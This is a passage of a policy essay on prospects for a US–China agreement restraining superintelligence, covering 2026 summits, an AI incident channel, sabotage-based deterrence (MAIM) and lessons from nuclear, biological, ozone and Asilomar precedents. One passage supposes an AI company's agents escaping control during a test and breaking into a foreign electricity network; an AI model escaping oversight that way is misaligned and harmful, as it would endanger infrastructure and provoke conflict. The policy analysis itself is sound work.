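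The United States has about seven times as much of the world's recent AI compute as China, so it has a lot to lose from an agreement that treats the two countries as equals. It may also be the only country with something valuable to offer China in return, which is access to chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy in November was the H200, which Bessent called second tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

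Export controls make it harder for China to race, but they also leave the United States with less to threaten it with. A country that can't buy the best chips loses nothing if a treaty's members refuse to sell them. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, cutting off American chips will be an even weaker penalty. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but the extra chips would shorten China's breakout time if the agreement collapsed.

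Chinese officials have reasons to suspect American calls for a slowdown. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wants to keep the export controls. To Beijing, this can look like a request that China stay behind. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and Collins reports that Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook".

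China's government has an obvious reason to prefer a slowdown by American companies alone, because that would help China catch up, while a freeze would keep it behind for as long as the freeze lasted. But China would also be in danger if an American system escaped control, and it has not refused to negotiate. Two weeks after Guo's comments, its government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

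### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their first summit, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When reporters asked which guardrails, he said "standard" ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The Next Web interpreted his remarks more as a signal of what was on the agenda than as an AI policy.

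The summit did create new bodies for managing the relationship, including a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that this board was meant for uncontroversial goods and left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". But the wider thaw did include chips. An expert in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased some controls, including those on the H200 chip, while China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November.

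China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Including AI in trade talks lets the same officials exchange concessions on chips, tariffs and AI, but a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt talks about safety.

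After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI".

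Neither statement explained which incidents the channel was for or what each side had to report. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, gives a better idea of what some people in Beijing wanted. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short and that the two sides would take up specific questions in November. The article suggests agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then setting rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report them. It also proposes giving more countries a voice.

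In the same article, California state senator Jerry McNerney thought that cooperation might move slowly in Washington and that California could try it first. California can't make a treaty with China, but it could test shared reporting standards on the many AI companies based in the state.

Officials were vague about the date of the November dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry referred the reporter to the department in charge. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that none of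 this included a commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong rules on the technology and wouldn't allow them.

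The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. As Bessent described it, the requirement could formally be met by giving a person ten seconds to approve a list of targets.

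It is unclear whether the separate November dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Abiri (2026) did the same in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November, five days after the presidents met. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange they promised, held a session quietly, or missed their own deadline. No published agreement on testing or reporting had come out of the dialogue by early December. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

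### Talking, warning and limiting

The two governments have made much more progress on some parts of what people sometimes call cooperation on AI safety than on others.

| | What they had agreed | What was still missing in early December |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks** | A dialogue on risks and benefits | A public record of the November session and any shared testing methods |
| **Crisis communication** | A channel for AI incidents, and a plan to sign a memorandum on military crises | Which incidents count, who answers, and what happens after a warning |
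| **Military use** | Human involvement in major decisions, by Bessent's account | A definition and a way to check |
| **Limits on development** | Nothing beyond an interest in "minimum guardrails" | Any limit at all |

The channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning that the agents were acting without orders, with technical details to help stop them, could prevent retaliation. Chinese officials would have to believe the warning, which would be easier if the people at both ends had already dealt with each other over smaller incidents.

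ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the September arrangements as an attempt to make stability between the countries depend less on their leaders' friendship. That would help any later treaty, which would have to outlast both leaders. But a channel works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Even that would leave out systems that a company uses for its own research but never releases, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin in those systems.

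None of these agreements changes a government's incentive to comply much. A country could race ahead in secret without breaking any of them, so inspectors would have no violation to find and the country would face no penalty. The agreements might make a later treaty easier to negotiate by giving the two sides a shared vocabulary and some practice. They could also let both governments look responsible while racing.

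### The United Nations and smaller countries

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all governments. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can limit what a country or company does, and both cover only non-military uses of AI.

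A panel can still help governments agree on the size of the danger, which matters because two governments with different estimates may face different incentives. On 21 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre reports that Finland and Norway also led a group of 22 countries that day in declaring that humans must keep control of AI.

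On 22 September António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his last address to world leaders. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland also wanted stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Xi arrived in Washington the next day for the visit that produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump therefore seems to object more to a global authority than to dealing with China. He would be more likely to accept an agreement that started with the United States and China and let others join later than one from the UN.

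While Xi was in Washington, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. As permanent members, the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so it can't impose a treaty on either of them. If both agreed to a treaty, the council could make it harder for other countries to ignore.

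Smaller countries could help enforce an agreement. The Netherlands makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and much of the memory. These countries could refuse to supply anyone who broke the agreement, which would raise L in the compliance formula. Countries that host data centres could check who is renting them. These checks matter because, under the American rules of 16 November, a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to use the same chip in another country.

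A country that neither superpower sees as the other's close ally could also supply inspectors or host the laboratory where they examine evidence. A group of countries with many customers between them could shut AI companies that don't meet basic safety requirements out of their markets, as Aguirre recommends. This would cost a company revenue, but it wouldn't stop a government from building superintelligence for its own use.

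Small countries' power over supplies also depends on their acting together. If the Netherlands stops selling chipmaking machines to a country that breaks the agreement, but another supplier fills the gap, the Netherlands loses a customer without doing that country much harm. Small countries would also have to be willing to withhold supplies from the United States, which many of them depend on for their defence.

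### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists think rival countries could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter any country from trying. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that nuclear powers deter each other from attacking.

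A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or damaging equipment, and move on to open cyberattacks. As a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to make these escalating steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary uses of AI. Alongside deterrence, they propose keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competing in chipmaking and other industries.

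Sabotage avoids the main weakness of punishment, since it happens before anyone gains a permanent advantage. It also doesn't have to work the first time. If a project takes two years and its rivals have a 10% chance of stopping it each month, the project has about an 8% chance of finishing. But most sabotage only delays a project, and a country that expects to be ruled by its rival may keep rebuilding.

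The threat also has to be believable. Suppose that China would lose 100 units if a rival succeeded, and that attacking an American data centre has a 10% chance of starting a war in which China would lose 300. The average loss from attacking is then 30. If the American project has only a 5% chance of success, the average loss from leaving it alone is 5, so attacking makes no sense. If the chance is 50%, that loss rises to 50, and attacking makes sense. The threat is therefore hardest to believe early on, when there is plenty of time to carry it out, and becomes believable when there may be little time left. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, so it would make sense sooner, and governments have used it before. The Stuxnet computer worm, for instance, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

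Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries would find it harder to follow each other's progress than MAIM assumes. They could miss a real attempt to build superintelligence, especially one that relied on better algorithms rather than an enormous new data centre. They could also attack over a false alarm. If each of two countries has a 2% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed, there is a 33% chance of at least one such mistake in ten years.

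In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that deterrence requires rivals to agree, at least roughly, on what would trigger an attack. Waiting until a rival builds superintelligence would be too late, and recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For example, AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a Chinese general who had chosen that as the trigger would have had to attack by now.

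Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). As the title suggests, the case for deterrence rests partly on how bad the alternatives are. A defender can say that governments don't trust each other enough for a treaty and will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Uncertainty about what would provoke sabotage may even make governments more careful, because it gives them a reason to stay well away from anything that might.

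That reply is strongest if both governments believe the line exists. Trump says he wants to win, the companies publish how quickly AI is speeding up their work, and no government has publicly threatened to attack a data centre over AI development. If the threat became serious, countries might disperse their data centres, bury them and hide their best research, which would make sabotage harder and false alarms more likely. A rival might then strike while it still could.

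Deterrence could also lead to a treaty. A government that feared an attack on its data centres would gain by proving that they were being used for ordinary work. The easiest way would be to let the other side's inspectors in, and it would want the same access in return. These mutual inspections would bring the two countries close to the kind of agreement that supporters of deterrence thought the countries would never sign.

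## What do earlier agreements on dangerous technology show?

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before, with results ranging from complete failure to nearly complete success. Five attempts are especially useful for thinking about AI. Two concern nuclear weapons, and the others concern biological weapons, the ozone layer and genetic engineering.

### The Baruch Plan

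In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the idea to scientists such as Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944. Early in 1946 a few consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, worked out a detailed plan. A UN agency would own the raw materials for nuclear fuel and carry out all nuclear activities with a military use. It would spread its plants over several countries so that no one country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

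President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it. He gave mining and refining back to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage.

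The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months, and each country would punish its own violators. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

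Better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Whichever side disclosed its secrets or disarmed first would have been worse off if the other then withdrew. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet plants. Historians think Stalin was determined to have his own bomb anyway. The United States and China would face a similar problem with a registry of AI chips, since it would show each country where to attack the other's data centres.

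Few of the people involved could judge the plan. It relied partly on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. Denaturing did not work, and Oppenheimer's colleagues on the government side knew too little physics to question it. Secrecy made this lack of knowledge worse. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed the United States had 196 bombs, when it had about seven.

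Scientists campaigned hard and won public respect, but Truman and a few people around him made the decisions. The public didn't clearly favor one policy. In polls from late 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. About 70% didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% expected other countries to discover it soon.

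### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It lets five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep nuclear weapons for the time being and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

Ireland proposed the basic idea of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty at the UN ten years before it was signed. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and persuaded them to work together on a treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ireland, a small country, needed the two superpowers to turn its idea into a treaty and press their allies to join.

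In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and only North Korea has left.

Some members cheated, and the inspectors didn't always notice. They mainly checked the sites that countries declared, so Iraq built a secret programme elsewhere. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium; 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test. The inspectors then committed to looking for undeclared material too, and more than 130 countries later accepted stricter inspections. Governments could learn the same way from a failed AI inspection only if the first violation they missed did no irreversible damage.

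The treaty has done much less about the weapons that already existed. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) calculates that about 9,745 of those warheads were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

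In May 2026 the NPT's members ended their review conference without an agreed statement for the third time in a row (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)). The United States blamed Iran, and Iran accused the Western nuclear powers of refusing to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the reluctance of the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss disarmament seriously.

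In November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has about 620 warheads, and SIPRI expects that even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China could object to a freeze on AI for the same reason while American companies are ahead.

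An AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China keep developing frontier AI while all other countries agreed not to. That could reduce the number of developers, but the most dangerous race, between the United States and China, would continue.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. Britain had proposed a ban a few months earlier, and the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. The convention forbids them to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

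The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) credits defectors with exposing the programme. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about 14 years after the convention took effect.

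This is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers in a closed country. If the programme had 30,000 employees, they did 420,000 person-years of work over 14 years before one major exposure. At that rate, a secret project with 50 people would have about a 0.01% chance of exposure each year. The comparison is rough, because many Soviet employees didn't know what their work was for. But it suggests that in a dictatorship, a person's annual chance of reporting a violation could be thousands of times lower than the 2% used as an example earlier.

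In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. The treaty's nearly universal membership had made biological weapons disreputable, but countries still had no way to find them under the treaty.

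### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut CFCs by half by the end of the century.

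Stricter limits became easier to accept as substitutes for CFCs became available. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could sell the replacements. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to end production by 1996. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every member without a new treaty, though in practice members decide by consensus. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty would instead let either the United States or China block a permanent change.

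A few industrial countries led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, but they needed almost every other country to join, because factories could otherwise have moved to countries outside it. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of switching away from CFCs. China and India joined after rich countries had agreed to the fund. Every member of the UN now belongs to the protocol.

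Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, according to the UN Environment Programme. The atmosphere is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in it for decades. By 2022, US government measurements showed that ozone-depleting chemicals in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes had fallen about halfway from their peak to their 1980 level. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

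Somebody violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on the gas CFC-11, and emissions began rising after 2012. Scientists who routinely sampled the air reported the increase in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China the following year. Emissions then fell again. It took more than five years to discover the violation, but that was soon enough, since the extra gas delayed the ozone layer's recovery only a little.

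### The Asilomar meeting

In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. Biologists around the world seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

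The participants agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions that depended on the estimated danger, and not to do the most dangerous ones. Discussion at the meeting helped improve the plan by putting much more weight on using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, which would limit the harm from a mistake. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid. It later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

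The pause lasted only about seven months, and little money was at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing competitors to copy the rat gene for insulin used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it under the rules. A pause among scientists who publish their work also can't stop a government from working in secret, as the Soviet Union was doing at about this time when it brought genetic engineering into its weapons programme.

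AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the principles. No funding body turned them into rules, and all three men went on to lead companies in the AI race.

### How AI compares

The table judges each case by the conditions that seem to have mattered most. Some entries are necessarily rough.

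| | Producers | How visible is the activity? | Gain from cheating | Substitutes | Time available | Could one violation be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | One, soon two | Large plants, but hidden in a closed country | Very large | None | About three years | Possibly |
| **NPT** | Five at first, with dozens capable later | Fuel plants and tests are fairly visible | Large | Civilian nuclear power and allies' protection | Years to decades | Rarely |
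| **Biological weapons** | Many possible | Hardly at all | Uncertain | Other weapons | Decades | Possibly, with a contagious disease |
| **Ozone layer** | A few dozen companies | Anyone can sample the air | Modest | Good ones within years | Decades | No |
| **Asilomar** | Many laboratories | Mostly through publication | Scientific credit | Safer experiments | Months | Scientists weren't sure |
| **Superintelligence** | Three leaders, dozens behind | Large data centres are visible, algorithms aren't | Potentially enormous | Existing AI, for many uses | Unknown, perhaps a few years | Possibly |

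An agreement on AI would have to cover both chips and research on algorithms. AI chips are somewhat like uranium, because inspectors can count them. Research on algorithms is more like work on biological weapons, which a small team can do in an ordinary building.

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case but probably the least like superintelligence. Stopping 95% of CFC production prevents most of the damage, but if countries stopped 95% of projects to build superintelligence, one of the rest could still cause the whole disaster. Substitutes also work less well for AI. Refrigerators can use a different gas, and hospitals can use today's AI for many tasks instead of a more advanced system, but a government that wants to dominate its rivals won't settle for an older system.

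Zaidi and Dafoe point out several other ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Private companies develop most AI and already earn a lot from it. A country that can reliably retaliate against an attack gains less from additional nuclear weapons, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Hiroshima had also shown everybody what the bomb could do, whereas the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 frightened executives but killed nobody.

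Some differences make agreement easier today. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers now know more about each other and their economic systems are less incompatible than those of the United States and the Soviet Union were. No country has a monopoly on advanced AI, so neither superpower would have to give up something the other lacked completely.

Open calls for plans played little part in any of the five cases. The main ideas came from scientists and officials who already had a way to reach decision-makers. Wider participation helped later, when experts improved the safety rules at Asilomar and almost every country joined the ozone treaty. This suggests that a person with a good plan for superintelligence should look early for someone who can get it into a negotiation. It doesn't prove that an open call would have failed, since nobody seriously tried one.

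### Why successful treaties can mislead

Countries choose which treaties to join, so a treaty can look effective even if it changes nothing. Suppose 100 countries are deciding whether to join a ban on some weapon, and the ban has no effect on which of them build it. The 80 that don't want the weapon all join. The other 20 build it, ten secretly after joining and ten openly without joining. Only 11% of members (10 out of 90) then build the weapon, compared with 100% of non-members, so the ban seems to work extremely well.

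Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, acknowledge that this selection bias is a "very real problem" in estimating what treaties achieve. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies of the NPT. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

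The best of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. At those rates, about half of non-members would try to get the bomb within ten years, compared with 11% of members. Only quite large hidden differences between the two groups would reverse the finding, but these are possible because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it.

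Low demand probably explains some of the restraint in the other cases too. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because the United States had nuclear ones and didn't expect to need both. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American protection instead. But a treaty can also reduce demand, because a country that trusts its neighbours not to build a weapon has less reason to want one. Demand for more capable AI is very high, so a treaty that only confirmed what countries already wanted wouldn't slow its development.

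The choice of cases adds another bias, because people remember treaties that worked and a few spectacular failures. Between 1920 and 1945, people also proposed putting aviation under international control because they feared what bombers would do to cities. Zaidi and Dafoe consider these proposals the next best comparison after the nuclear case, but few people have heard of them. A fair sample would include many such plans that never reached a vote.

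The Baruch Plan is also only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed how it ended. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how people behaved along the way, including how they used secrecy to win arguments and how each government reacted when the other asked it to disclose first.
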